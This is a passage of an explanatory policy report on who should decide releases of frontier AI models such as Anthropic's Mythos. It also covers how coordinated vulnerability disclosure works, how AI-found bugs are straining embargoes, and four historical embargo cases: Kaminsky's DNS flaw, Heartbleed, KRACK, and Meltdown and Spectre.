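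### Why critics call it licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank, had already argued there that the voluntary scheme was voluntary in name only. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also published by the think tank, he concedes that no single step amounts to licensing. But he argues that together the steps let the government make much the same decisions as a licensing agency, including what standards a model must meet, who can use it early and when the public gets it.

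The threat behind the requests is central to his argument. Anthropic launched a model, and the government restricted it three days later. Two weeks after that, officials asked OpenAI to limit its own launch. OpenAI could legally refuse, but it had just seen that the government might then restrict its model too.

Others share Conner's view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, describes the scheme as involuntary preapproval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also calls it de facto licensing.

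The intimidation claim is harder to prove. Axios's source said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline, so it may have cooperated for other reasons. There are also only two cases. But whatever OpenAI's motives were, in both cases the developer wanted a general release and the government decided when it could have one.

The system also lacks the protections that normally come with a licence, such as a published standard, written reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal. Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without a statute, and that the courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. An informal system avoids this problem as long as no developer sues.

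Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing. The government had not carried out a formal test or agreed on a threshold for what was too dangerous, and it acted after customers had begun to rely on the model. The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Defense Department was trying to designate a "supply chain risk", so outsiders could not tell whether it was acting out of caution or hostility.

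Few of these critics want the government to have no role. Conner accepts that the restrictions on Anthropic may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic similarly wrote, on the day it lost access to its own models, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

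### Should the developer decide?

One argument for leaving the decision to developers is that they can act faster than the government. Some partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks when Anthropic announced Glasswing, and they went on to find thousands of flaws while the government was still writing its rules. Officials did not produce a framework until August, and they left important terms in it undefined. If Anthropic had decided in April to wait for the framework, defenders would have lost four months.

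Developers also know their models best. Anthropic could quickly compare Fable with eight other models and show that Amazon's finding was less alarming than it looked. This knowledge justifies involving the developer but not necessarily letting it decide, since an outside body with access to the same models could have run the same comparison.

The first objection to letting Anthropic decide is that nobody outside the company had set criteria for choosing the members of Glasswing. Its choice determined which organisations could use its best tool to defend themselves before attackers had something similar, and those it turned down had nowhere to appeal.

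Commercial ties make this worse. Nolan notes that Anthropic has computing deals with Amazon's cloud business, Google and Nvidia, and all three were among the eleven outside launch partners. Companies that were left out may suspect favouritism, even though any sensible list would probably include these three because so much of the world's computing depends on them. The free credits are also good marketing, since members who build their security work around Mythos will probably pay to keep using it.

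The hardest choices are between countries. Suppose Anthropic adopted the simple rule that credible defenders get the model first. To an American company, the most credible defenders may be the firms that run infrastructure for American customers. Someone in a smaller country might trust their own government's cybersecurity agency more, and want it to have the model before potential attackers do.

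A more ambitious rule, such as giving access only where it would strengthen democracy, would be even harder to apply. Anthropic would have to decide which governments are democratic enough, what to do about an ally that is becoming less democratic, and how to respond if Russia or China demanded the same access as its neighbours. If two sides in a country each claim to be the legitimate government, giving the model to one of them could affect who wins. Political scientists disagree about how to measure democracy even with years of hindsight, and Anthropic's staff have no mandate from the people their answers would affect.

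Anthropic doesn't claim that it should always make these decisions. In April it suggested that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be the best home for large cybersecurity projects like Glasswing. It did not propose that such a body decide on releases, but by the end of June it was also asking for binding rules that would apply equally to every frontier developer.

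Giving the decision to one country's government would not remove favouritism. When the US government began to restore access to Mythos 5, American organisations got it first and Glasswing's foreign partners had to wait. Conner points out that favouritism could also occur within a country. Under secret rules, a president could give the Republican National Committee early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the Democratic National Committee, and the public might never find out.

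## How does computer security coordinate the disclosure of vulnerabilities?

Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), people who find a flaw in software first tell the vendor (the company or project that makes the software). Most countries don't legally require finders to do this or vendors to respond. The system depends on the threat that a finder who gets tired of waiting will publish the flaw.

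### One flaw, from report to publication

Suppose a researcher finds that opening a certain kind of photo lets an attacker take over a phone. On 2 March she sends the phone's manufacturer a description of the flaw and a short program that triggers it. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with the NSA and agencies in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain, suggests that vendors reply within two or three business days. It also advises them to keep these reports out of customer support, where staff may overlook them or disclose them by accident.

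The manufacturer's engineers run her program and confirm the flaw. They then score its severity, usually with CVSS, a scale from 0 to 10 that reflects how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it could do. This one gets 8.8, so fixing it takes priority over new features. The manufacturer also gives it a CVE number, a public identifier that lets everyone check they mean the same flaw.

By early May the engineers have written a fix, looked for the same mistake elsewhere in their code and sent the fix to the researcher, who checks that it works. The manufacturer wants to include the fix in the monthly update due on 26 May. The researcher agrees to keep the flaw secret until then, an arrangement called an embargo. On 26 May the manufacturer ships the update with an advisory that describes the flaw, lists the affected versions and credits the researcher, who publishes her own account the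 same day.

The flaw and its fix are published together because a skilled attacker can work out the flaw from the fix by comparing the old code with the new. If the manufacturer released the fix without mentioning the flaw, fewer users would install the fix.

### When many vendors share the flaw

Now suppose the mistake is in a free image library that forty companies have built into their products. If the phone manufacturer publishes on 26 May, it protects its own customers but exposes those of the other thirty-nine companies. The researcher probably doesn't know who those companies are, and some of them may not know that they use the library.

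A coordinator is useful in this situation. The best known is CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, whose *CVD in a Nutshell* shows the coordinator as an optional go-between for finders, vendors and the organisations that install the patches. In the photo case, the coordinator would check the report, work out which products might contain the library, and privately ask each vendor whether its product was affected and how long a fix would take. It would then negotiate one publication date for all the vendors.

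The coordinator also helps to settle disputes. CERT/CC lists disagreements over whether to publish at all, how much detail to include, when to publish and whether to extend a deadline. A third party with no product to sell can often ease these disputes, but it cannot order a vendor to write a patch.

Early guidance on disclosure assumed one finder and one vendor. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, wrote *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* for cases with more parties. Help Net Security's *FIRST releases updated coordination principles for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* explains that open-source components and long supply chains had made the two-party rules inadequate. The guidelines cover cases such as flaws that become public before the vendors have finished fixing them. Their basic advice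 is to build contacts with other vendors before an emergency, keep everyone informed, and plan for going public early if a flaw leaks.

A disclosure date that suits all forty companies is hard to find. Waiting for the slowest company leaves every company's users exposed for longer, and each company that joins the embargo adds people who could leak the vulnerability. CISA's guidance warns about both problems.

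### From secrecy to a standard

CERT/CC began in 1988, after a self-copying program called the Morris worm disabled a large part of the early internet. In its first years it passed reports of flaws to vendors and published nothing until the vendors had a fix. Many researchers came to believe that vendors were using this silence to avoid fixing the flaws. In 1993 some of them started Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could post the full details of a flaw, often with code to exploit it.

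Supporters of full disclosure argued that public embarrassment makes vendors fix flaws, and that system administrators can't protect themselves against flaws they don't know about. Vendors replied that criminals also read the disclosures. Both arguments were right, and the compromise was to give vendors a limited time before publication. In 2000, CERT/CC adopted a policy of publishing vulnerabilities 45 days after the first report, normally whether or not the vendor had a patch.

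Vendors called the compromise "responsible disclosure", a term that annoyed finders because it implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible. "Coordinated disclosure" became the usual term after Microsoft adopted it in 2010.

The practice then became an international standard. ISO/IEC 29147, from 2014, describes how a vendor should receive reports and publish advisories, and its companion, ISO/IEC 30111, covers how to investigate and fix the flaw internally. According to CERT/CC, the US Commerce Department brought researchers and vendors together in 2015 to look for points of agreement. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020) required federal civilian agencies to publish a policy on how outsiders can report flaws in the agencies' systems.

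The 2026 guidance from CISA and its partners builds on ISO/IEC 29147. It recommends that vendors promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith, accept reports from people of any nationality, and avoid non-disclosure agreements. It does not give a standard number of days before disclosure. A vendor's policy can set a fixed period, a minimum, a maximum or a starting point for negotiation.

### Why the deadline matters

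A vendor pays for a fix, while its customers suffer most of the harm from a delay. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, modelled this as a game between a vendor and a public body that chooses the disclosure date. Left alone, the vendor usually releases its patch later than is best for society. The public body can correct this by shortening the time before disclosure, despite having no direct power over the vendor.

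Google's researchers reached the same conclusion from experience. For over a decade they let vendors choose the disclosure date, according to Google Project Zero (2019), a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software. Many fixes took more than six months, and some flaws were never fixed. Project Zero therefore gave every vendor 90 days, after which it would publish the details whether or not there was a fix. If a vendor refuses to fix a flaw, Project Zero publishes straight away, so the vendor can't keep a report secret by dismissing it.

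By July 2025 the team had extended only 10 of about 2,100 deadlines under this policy, including the one for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. The deadline is 7 days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. In early 2015 the team added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors about to ship a fix, because one vendor's monthly update had been due two days after its deadline.

Since that change, vendors have fixed about 85% of the reported flaws within 90 days and another 12% within the grace period. One vendor's response times improved by 40% over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These are Project Zero's own figures with no comparison group, and a company may respond faster to Google's researchers than to a student. But the results are much better than those the same researchers got without deadlines.

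One objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that it endangers users. Project Zero responds that its reports usually describe only one part of a working attack, and that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could find another flaw anyway. This argument was reasonable when completing an attack took weeks of expert work.

In 2021 Project Zero changed its policy to "90+30". If a vendor fixed the flaw within 90 days, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users could install the patch. In July 2025 it began a trial in which it names the vendor, the product and the deadline within about a week of each report, but gives no technical details. Willis (2025) explains that a chip maker may finish a fix long before phone manufacturers put it into their products, leaving users exposed in the meantime. Willis wrote that the early notice would not help attackers.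 That claim is harder to defend now that attackers can use an AI model to search the named product for flaws.

Linux distributors, who package the same open-source software for different users, have a much shorter limit. They share a private mailing list, and Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets the maximum embargo at 14 days and recommends less than 7. The list's founder, Solar Designer (2012), argued in *distros & linux-distros embargo period and message format* that a short limit means distributors who are ready don't have to wait for the others, users get fixes sooner, and there is less time for a leak or for somebody else to find the flaw. In 2023 Solar Designer conceded that 14 days is sometimes too short, especially for flaws in processors.

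The list also has published rules about who can join, unlike Project Glasswing. An applicant needs users outside its own organisation and a public record, going back at least a year, of shipping fixes within 10 days of disclosure. Someone already trusted has to vouch for it, and the discussion of its application takes place in public. Members can use what they learn only to fix the flaw, and can't give their paying customers an early patch. If a member leaks something, it has to tell the list immediately and investigate.

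Even closely related groups disagree about when an embargo starts. The Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs* allows an embargo of 7 days, or exceptionally 14, starting when a fix exists. On the distributors' mailing list, the embargo starts with the first message, whether or not a fix exists. The kernel team therefore tells people who find bugs not to contact the list until the fix is ready.

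### Does disclosure speed up patching?

The best-known test of whether public disclosure speeds up patching is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a company that ran a public database of flaws, and used a statistical model of waiting times to compare how quickly vendors patched flaws before and after disclosure.

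Disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If a vendor had a 1% chance of releasing a patch each day without disclosure and a 2.5% chance with it, the median wait would fall from about 69 days to about 27. Vendors also responded faster to severe flaws and to flaws that CERT/CC had disclosed. Open-source projects responded faster than companies selling closed software.

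The effect is large, and Arora and colleagues found consistent results in a second dataset. But the disclosed flaws weren't chosen at random. People may publish flaws that are unusually serious or easy to fix, and no model can fully correct for that. The data are also from the early 2000s, before automatic updates became common. The study is good evidence that publication puts pressure on vendors, but we can't use it to judge whether 90 days is better than 45.

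### When the law requires a report

The state can also apply pressure. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, found that vendors patched faster when under legislative pressure. China and the European Union have since passed reporting laws that work in very different ways.

China's rules came into force in September 2021. A vendor that learns of a flaw in its product must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Finders can't normally publish a flaw before the vendor has a patch. They also can't publish tools made for exploiting flaws, or give details of an unpublished flaw to any foreign organisation except the product's maker. A finder in China therefore can't threaten a slow vendor with publication and has to rely on the state to apply pressure.

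The Chinese state also learns about flaws while they can still be exploited. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that parts of the government might be able to stockpile them for attacks.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires every vendor selling in the EU to have a disclosure policy. Its reporting duties, which apply from September 2026, cover only severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting. The vendor must send a first warning within 24 hours, a fuller report within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU agency that waited until September for access to Mythos.

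The Act leaves finders free to publish, so it adds to the pressure on vendors. But 24 hours is rarely long enough to write a patch, and a collection of reports on unpatched flaws is an attractive target for spies. Dozens of security experts raised this objection in an open letter in 2023. The final law lets the national team delay forwarding a report if there are good security reasons.

### What AI-found bugs have done to embargoes

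An embargo assumes that attackers don't already know about the flaw. Linux maintainers began to doubt this in early 2026. Willy Tarreau, who works on the kernel's security list, is quoted in Willison (2026) as saying that the list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and perhaps ten a week over the past year, with worthless AI output accounting for the increase. Since January it had received five to ten a day, most of them correct. Every day, Tarreau was also seeing two people report the same bug, which was new.

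In April, Stanley (2026), who runs disclosure for several large projects, described their processes as "bursting at the seams" in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* and asked other maintainers whether there was any point in keeping AI-found flaws secret. Greg Kroah-Hartman (2026), a senior kernel developer, replied that different groups were reporting the same flaw within the few days it took to merge a fix. Willy Tarreau (2026) wrote that "embargoes now play against security", because users stay exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, pointed to maintainers of widely used DNS servers who seemed to agree.

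The Linux kernel project changed its rules in May. Its developers now treat any bug found with AI as public, and Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing*. He also said that duplicate reports had made the private mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable", according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*. In the Linux kernel documentation, the developers still ask finders not to post the program that triggers the bug, and to report privately if they are unsure.

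AI also makes it harder to hide the purpose of a fix. Jeff Kaufman's *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures* (2026) describes what happened when the researcher Hyunwoo Kim posted a kernel fix openly but explained its importance only to a closed list. Someone else noticed the fix, realised what it was for and said so publicly, which ended the embargo. Kaufman then gave the fix to three AI models, and all three identified it as a security patch.

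Some people on Stanley's thread thought giving up embargoes would be a mistake. Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, distinguished between a flaw that a small model can find on a home computer and one that takes Anthropic tens of thousands of dollars of computing to find. Only the first is obviously available to everybody. He also argued that dropping the embargo doesn't reduce the work, and that treating every bug as an emergency would slow maintainers down. Another contributor, quoted by Bachmeyer (2026), said that public reports help attackers and put more time pressure on volunteers.

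A case from the autumn supports Dahlman. The security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of websites. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of coordination in which PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes while companies such as Cloudflare prepared protections. Another security firm, Wiz, independently found the same flaw, reported it and joined the effort. The embargo was still useful, but it depended on Wiz's cooperation.

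*Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (Valsorda, 2026), by a former security lead for the Go programming language, argues that finding flaws is no longer the scarce skill. Maintainers and attackers can run the same models, it says, and both now struggle to tell which results are real. If so, a private report gives a maintainer much less than it used to.

Finders have responded by shortening their deadlines. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced in November that Project Zero was dropping its 90+30 policy, which gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw and then held back the details for another 30. Her team was finding several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and attackers could turn a patch into an attack almost immediately, so the 30-day wait after a fix no longer protected anybody. The deadline for vendors will fall to 60 days in February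 2027 and to 30 days in January 2028, according to *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline* (Arghire, 2026). By contrast, OpenAI's earlier policy, *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025), left timelines open-ended because the company expected AI to find more complex bugs that would take longer to fix.

Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut the company's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest. The change takes effect in 2027, according to Zorz's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* (2026).

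Most vendors are not yet fast enough for this. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* lists 57 reports from 2026 that vendors had closed by 3 November. Vendors closed only 19 of these within 30 days and 36 within 60, and these figures overstate their speed because the slowest cases are still open. Six more reports had passed the 90-day deadline without a fix, five of them for Google's Android and Pixel products.

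Response times also vary widely between vendors. FreeType, an open-source project that makes software for displaying fonts, closed each of its four reports within four days. Imagination, which designs graphics chips, took 84 to 101 days, and the companies that use its designs still had to pass the fixes on to their customers.

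## What happened when many companies had to keep one vulnerability secret?

An embargo is hardest to keep when a flaw affects many companies and all of them need to know about it. Of four well-documented embargoes of this kind between 2008 and 2018, three ended early. In each of the three, people outside the group had found the flaw themselves or noticed signs of the work on a fix.

### Kaminsky's DNS flaw, 2008

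The domain name system (DNS) turns a name such as example.com into the numeric address of a server. Internet providers store these answers for a while, and an attacker who gets a false answer stored can send the provider's customers to a fake site. To do this, the attacker has to guess a random number, one of about 65,000, and normally gets only a few tries. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, found a way to get almost unlimited tries by looking up many names that didn't exist.

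Kaminsky's test attacks took as little as ten seconds, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Flaw at the Heart of the Internet* (2008). The flaw was in the design of DNS, so no single company could fix it for everyone. Kaminsky rang Paul Vixie, whose organisation supported the most widely used DNS software. Vixie understood the problem in under a minute and asked him never to describe it over a mobile phone again.

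On 31 March 2008, 16 researchers met at Microsoft's campus to plan a response. Some had boarded their flights without knowing what the flaw was. They agreed that all vendors should release their patches on the same day, so that no vendor's patch would put the others' customers at risk, according to the Securosis (2008) announcement. The group also chose a fix that revealed little about the flaw. It made attackers guess a second random number as well as the first, which raised the number of combinations from 65,536 to about a billion.

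CERT/CC then had to find everyone who had written their own DNS software, without revealing why it was asking. Faber (2008), in *Responsible Disclosure*, describes how the centre first sent a survey with no details, then a technical message with the timetable. It contacted about 150 vendors. The vulnerability stayed secret for 14 weeks, and the vendors released their patches together on 8 July. Some vendors had already given their patches to large internet providers such as Comcast, according to ADTmag's *Massive Patch Coming for DNS Vulnerability* (2008).

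Kaminsky planned to withhold the details for about a month, until a conference in early August, so that companies had time to install the patch. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public before then, a request many disliked. Changing a company's DNS servers can disrupt its network, and this patch did not work properly with some firewalls, so administrators wanted to know what they were protecting against. Thomas Ptacek of Matasano Security wrote that he doubted there was much to the announcement. Other researchers pointed out that the mystery was good publicity for Kaminsky's talk.

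Kaminsky explained the flaw to Ptacek and another sceptic on a conference call, and both changed their minds. Then Halvar Flake, a German researcher who thought silence was doing more harm than speculation, read some introductory material on DNS, including the German Wikipedia article, and posted a guess that was largely right. On 21 July, a detailed explanation appeared on Matasano's site. The company had written it in advance for the day the details became public, according to the apology that CircleID quotes. Matasano quickly took the post down, but others had already copied it.

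The details stayed secret for 13 days after the patch. Public attack code appeared two days after the leak, and Faber dates the first confirmed attacks to 30 July. In an early attack, someone took over some of AT&T's servers and used them to show a fake Google home page full of advertisements.

Many organisations had not yet installed the patch. In Faber's data, 70% of home users were vulnerable at first and 47% after the first weekend. Among organisations' servers, 62% were vulnerable at first, and a quarter still were after a month. VentureBeat reported that the unprotected share of visitors to a test page Kaminsky ran also fell, from 86% to just over half.

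Faber concludes that the long private phase added little risk, that the leak caused attacks before patching was complete, and that the planned 30 days would have been enough. The last conclusion is optimistic, because many servers were still vulnerable after a month. But patching had levelled off by then, so a somewhat longer wait might not have helped much.

We don't know whether criminals learned the details before the leak. The security writer Bruce Schneier was sure in *The DNS Vulnerability* that they had, because so many people knew. Faber's record of underground chat channels offers little support for this. One reaction to the July announcement was "haha nice", and the details later appeared in the channels as links to public web pages. But a criminal with a working attack would have had good reason not to mention it.

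Many experts told MIT Technology Review that the case went about as well as it could have. It went well partly because Kaminsky wanted the flaw fixed and knew whom to call. Nobody was in charge of fixing flaws across the internet, and someone with fewer contacts might not have got the vendors into one room.

### Heartbleed, 2014

OpenSSL is free software that many websites use to encrypt their connections. One feature lets a computer check whether a connection is still open by sending a short message and its length, and asking the other side to repeat the message. OpenSSL did not check that the stated length was correct. An attacker could send almost nothing, claim to have sent about 64,000 bytes, and get back whatever was in that part of the server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

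An unpaid volunteer introduced the Heartbleed bug in 2011, according to *The Human Side of Heartbleed* (Schneier, 2014). It went unnoticed for more than two years, until Neel Mehta of Google discovered it around 21 March 2014. Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, discovered it independently within two weeks, on 2 or 3 April.

*The Matter of Heartbleed* (Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues) reconstructs who knew about the flaw and when. Google patched its own servers on 21 March but did not tell OpenSSL's developers until 1 April. CloudFlare, which handles traffic for many other websites, learned of the flaw the day before OpenSSL did. Akamai, a similar company, learned on 4 April, and Facebook also had advance notice. Red Hat, Debian and a few other makers of operating systems had less than 24 hours' notice.

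Most companies had no warning. Ubuntu, Cisco and Juniper found out from the public announcement, and so did Chromium, the project behind Google's own browser. Slashdot's *Heartbleed Sparks 'Responsible' Disclosure Debate* adds Amazon Web Services, Twitter and Yahoo to the list. It also reports that many people thought Google should have told OpenSSL immediately.

Codenomicon had reported the flaw to Finland's national cybersecurity centre, which told OpenSSL on 7 April. OpenSSL's developers now knew that two teams had found it, and they published the flaw and the fix the same day, 17 days after Google discovered it. Jussi Eronen of the Finnish centre thought the developers should have kept the flaw within security circles for longer.

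OpenSSL's decision is easier to defend than Google's delay. Two discoveries in two weeks made a third plausible, and news of the flaw was already spreading privately. Google's delay, by contrast, left the people responsible for the software unaware of the flaw for the first 11 days, while protecting Google and, towards the end, CloudFlare's customers.

Durumeric and colleagues estimate that between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the world's million most popular were vulnerable before the announcement. All but five of the top 100 sites were safe within a day, and all of the top 500 within two. Across the top million, 11% of encrypted sites were still vulnerable after two days. Patching levelled off after about two weeks, and 3% were still vulnerable almost two months after the announcement.

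Installing the patch also did not fully protect a site, because attackers could already have copied its encryption key. Of the sites still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their security certificates within the next month. Among those, 14% kept the same key, so the new certificate gave no protection if that key had been stolen.

Attackers began trying to exploit the flaw within 24 hours of the announcement. Durumeric and colleagues found no earlier attempts in traffic recorded at four sites, but those sites are a tiny part of the internet. The Illawarra Mercury mentions evidence from the Electronic Frontier Foundation of one possible attack in November 2013. It also mentions a Bloomberg report that the NSA had known about the flaw for at least two years, which the agency denied.

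Three weeks after the announcement, Durumeric and colleagues began writing to the operators of servers that were still vulnerable. They wrote in two waves to compare operators who had received a message with those who had not. The messages increased patching by 47%, even though Heartbleed had been major news for weeks by then.

### KRACK, 2017

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, the phone and the router exchange four messages to set up an encryption key. An attacker within range could resend the third message, which made the phone install the same key again and reset the counters that keep the encryption from repeating. The attacker could then decrypt some of the phone's traffic. The mistake was in the Wi-Fi standard, so even products that followed it correctly were vulnerable.

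In mid-July 2017, Mathy Vanhoef, who discovered the attack, wrote to the vendors whose products he had tested, including OpenBSD, a free operating system known for its focus on security. After talking to them, he realised how widespread the problem was and asked CERT/CC for help. CERT/CC sent out a broad notification on 28 August, and the embargo, originally due to end around then, was extended to 16 October.

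OpenBSD's developers had already complained that the original six weeks were too long. Theo de Raadt, who leads the project, told Vanhoef that it was discouraging for volunteers to write a fix and then hold it back. As a compromise, Vanhoef let them release the fix without saying what it was for. They did so on 30 August, 47 days before the public announcement.

OpenBSD had Vanhoef's permission and kept to the original date, though people often describe what it did as breaking the embargo. Stefan Sperling, an OpenBSD developer, defended the decision in a statement that appears in *Embargoes handling*, part of isopenbsdsecu.re, a website about the system's security. He argued that a longer embargo left users exposed to anyone else who knew about the flaw, and that OpenBSD did not know who those people were.

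Vanhoef later called his compromise a bad decision, because somebody could have found the flaw by studying the fix. Nobody is known to have done so, and the flaw stayed secret until 16 October. He still announced that OpenBSD would receive future notifications closer to the end of an embargo.

Coordinators sometimes do the same. Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, told a US Senate committee on behalf of CERT/CC that coordinators may have to withhold notice from a vendor whose policy conflicts with an embargo, and gave KRACK as an example. This protects the other vendors' users, but the excluded vendor's users may have to wait longer for a fix.

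Exclusion also has limits, because an excluded group can find the flaw itself and is free to disclose it. In 2018, OpenBSD was outside the embargo on a processor flaw called Lazy FPU and had not agreed to keep it secret. Its developers said they had found the flaw on their own. De Raadt discussed it at a conference, and Colin Percival, a former security officer of the FreeBSD operating system, wrote a working attack in a couple of hours, which made the embargo pointless.

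For the vendors that did wait, the value of early notice varied. CERT/CC's *Wi-Fi Protected Access (WPA) handshake traffic can be manipulated to induce nonce* (2017) shows that ASUS and D-Link were notified on 28 August. Both were still waiting for fixes from chip makers seven weeks later, in the week of the announcement. LANCOM, a German maker of network equipment, heard about the flaw only on 16 October and promised patches for that Friday. The products differ, so the comparison isn't entirely fair, but advance notice is little use to a router maker if its chip supplier isn't ready.

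### Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–18

Modern processors save time by predicting what a program will do next and doing the work in advance. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in the cache, a small, fast memory. Meltdown and Spectre let a malicious program use these traces to work out data it was not allowed to read, such as another program's passwords. Cloud companies were at particular risk because their customers share computers.

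Google's Project Zero reported the Meltdown and Spectre flaws to chip makers in June 2017. After consulting the companies, it extended its usual disclosure deadline to 9 January 2018, as SecurityWeek's *Tech Giants Hit by Meltdown, Spectre Respond to Lawmakers* reported. Intel (2018) told Congress that a core group of companies developed the fixes first. Intel then gave some computer makers and cloud providers, under confidentiality agreements, the information they needed to install the fixes.

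The companies inside the embargo could not all talk to each other. *Kernel hacking behind closed doors* (Gleixner, 2019) describes how this looked to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most cloud servers. Microsoft and Apple learned of the flaws in August. The Linux distributors Red Hat and SUSE were told in September, but Intel assigned a separate team to each and did not let the two companies share information. According to the kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman, quoted in eWeek, Oracle, which also sells a version of Linux, heard nothing from Intel.

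Gleixner and the other maintainers of the kernel's processor code received partial information about Meltdown in October. Intel told them about Spectre on 21 December, less than two weeks before it became public. Developers produced three competing sets of Spectre patches, but nobody had enough information to settle the arguments about them. Gleixner writes that all three sets were broken.

Other fixes had serious faults. Manion lists Intel updates that made computers unstable and a Microsoft update that stopped some computers with AMD chips from starting. An early Meltdown fix for Windows 7 let any user take complete control of the machine. Manion blames the complexity of the flaws and, in some cases, the lack of preparation time. More cooperation between vendors would have helped with the lack of time but might not have solved the problem of complexity.

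The secret came out largely because Linux developers work in public. Researchers in Graz, Austria, had published a patch called KAISER without knowing that it would help block Meltdown. By autumn, according to the Daily Herald, they had noticed that programmers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft were suddenly working on the patch without being open about why. In November, another researcher spotted a similar change in a test version of Windows.

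On 2 January, the British news site The Register wrote about the flaws. The companies went public the next day, six days ahead of schedule. Google (2018) explained that press reports and speculation had increased the risk of an attack. Manion thought a secret of this size was unlikely to last so long. Several research teams had also discovered the flaws independently.

US authorities learned of Meltdown and Spectre when the public did. At a Senate hearing that MeriTalk covered, Senator John Thune said that only IBM had reported contacting the government before 3 January, and that no vendor had asked CERT/CC for help. Some Chinese companies knew earlier, including the computer maker Lenovo and the cloud provider Alibaba, according to Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*. A former NSA employee told the reporters that the Chinese government almost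 certainly knew as well. Researchers found no evidence that anyone had misused the information, and Alibaba called the idea that it might have shared the information "speculative and baseless".

Intel replied that it had told only companies that could help protect users and had planned to brief governments shortly before 9 January. It argued that telling the operators of power grids or hospitals would not have sped up the fixes and would have made a leak more likely. Intel was probably right about the fixes, but those organisations also needed to know what to do once the news broke. The Department of Homeland Security at first linked to advice that only a new processor would fully remove the flaws, and later told people to install patches. Manion says that the surprise also distracted from more urgent security problems.

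The embargo helped the largest cloud companies compete with smaller ones, even if nobody intended it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft could say almost immediately that their cloud customers were largely protected, while DigitalOcean was still testing a fix on 19 January. "Other folks had a six-month head start," complained Bryan Cantrill, chief technology officer of Joyent, another small provider.

Manion still judged the process "reasonably successful", because the big providers' updates protected many users at once. His main criticism was that the companies put too much weight on preventing leaks. He would have told more vendors, and at least the US government, sooner.

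Linux developers and chip makers worked together more closely on the next few processor flaws, and Gleixner describes that work as "almost business as usual". The developers then wrote formal rules. Since the kernel community is not a legal entity that can sign confidentiality agreements, its members make a pledge instead. Anyone who breaks it loses access to current and future discussions. The developers call this "a highly effective deterrent", but the rules were new in 2019 and Gleixner gives no example of anyone being punished under them.

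### Comparing the four

| Case | Who knew in advance | Length of embargo | Why it ended early | Consequence for early movers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaminsky, 2008 | CERT/CC contacted about 150 vendors | 14 weeks before the patch, then 13 days for the details | An outsider guessed the flaw, and Matasano published its explanation | Criticism; Matasano apologised |
| Heartbleed, 2014 | About a dozen known organisations, some for less than a day | 17 days | A second team found the flaw | None known |
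| KRACK, 2017 | Dozens of vendors | About three months; seven weeks for most vendors | It didn't, despite OpenBSD's early patch | Later notice for OpenBSD in future |
| Meltdown and Spectre, 2017–18 | Chip makers, large cloud and software firms, and some of their customers | About seven months | Outsiders noticed the fixes, and the press reported on them | None known; Linux developers later adopted exclusion |

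These cases are famous because they affected so many people and, mostly, because something went wrong. When an embargo ends on time, users see an ordinary update and few people write about the months of coordination behind it. Over 30 years and tens of thousands of cases, Manion knew of only a few leaks by organisations that CERT/CC had notified, which is probably fewer than one in a thousand. But most of those cases presumably involved fewer vendors, and CERT/CC can count only the leaks it hears about. The failure rate for large embargoes could be anywhere between Manion's figure and the three in four seen here.

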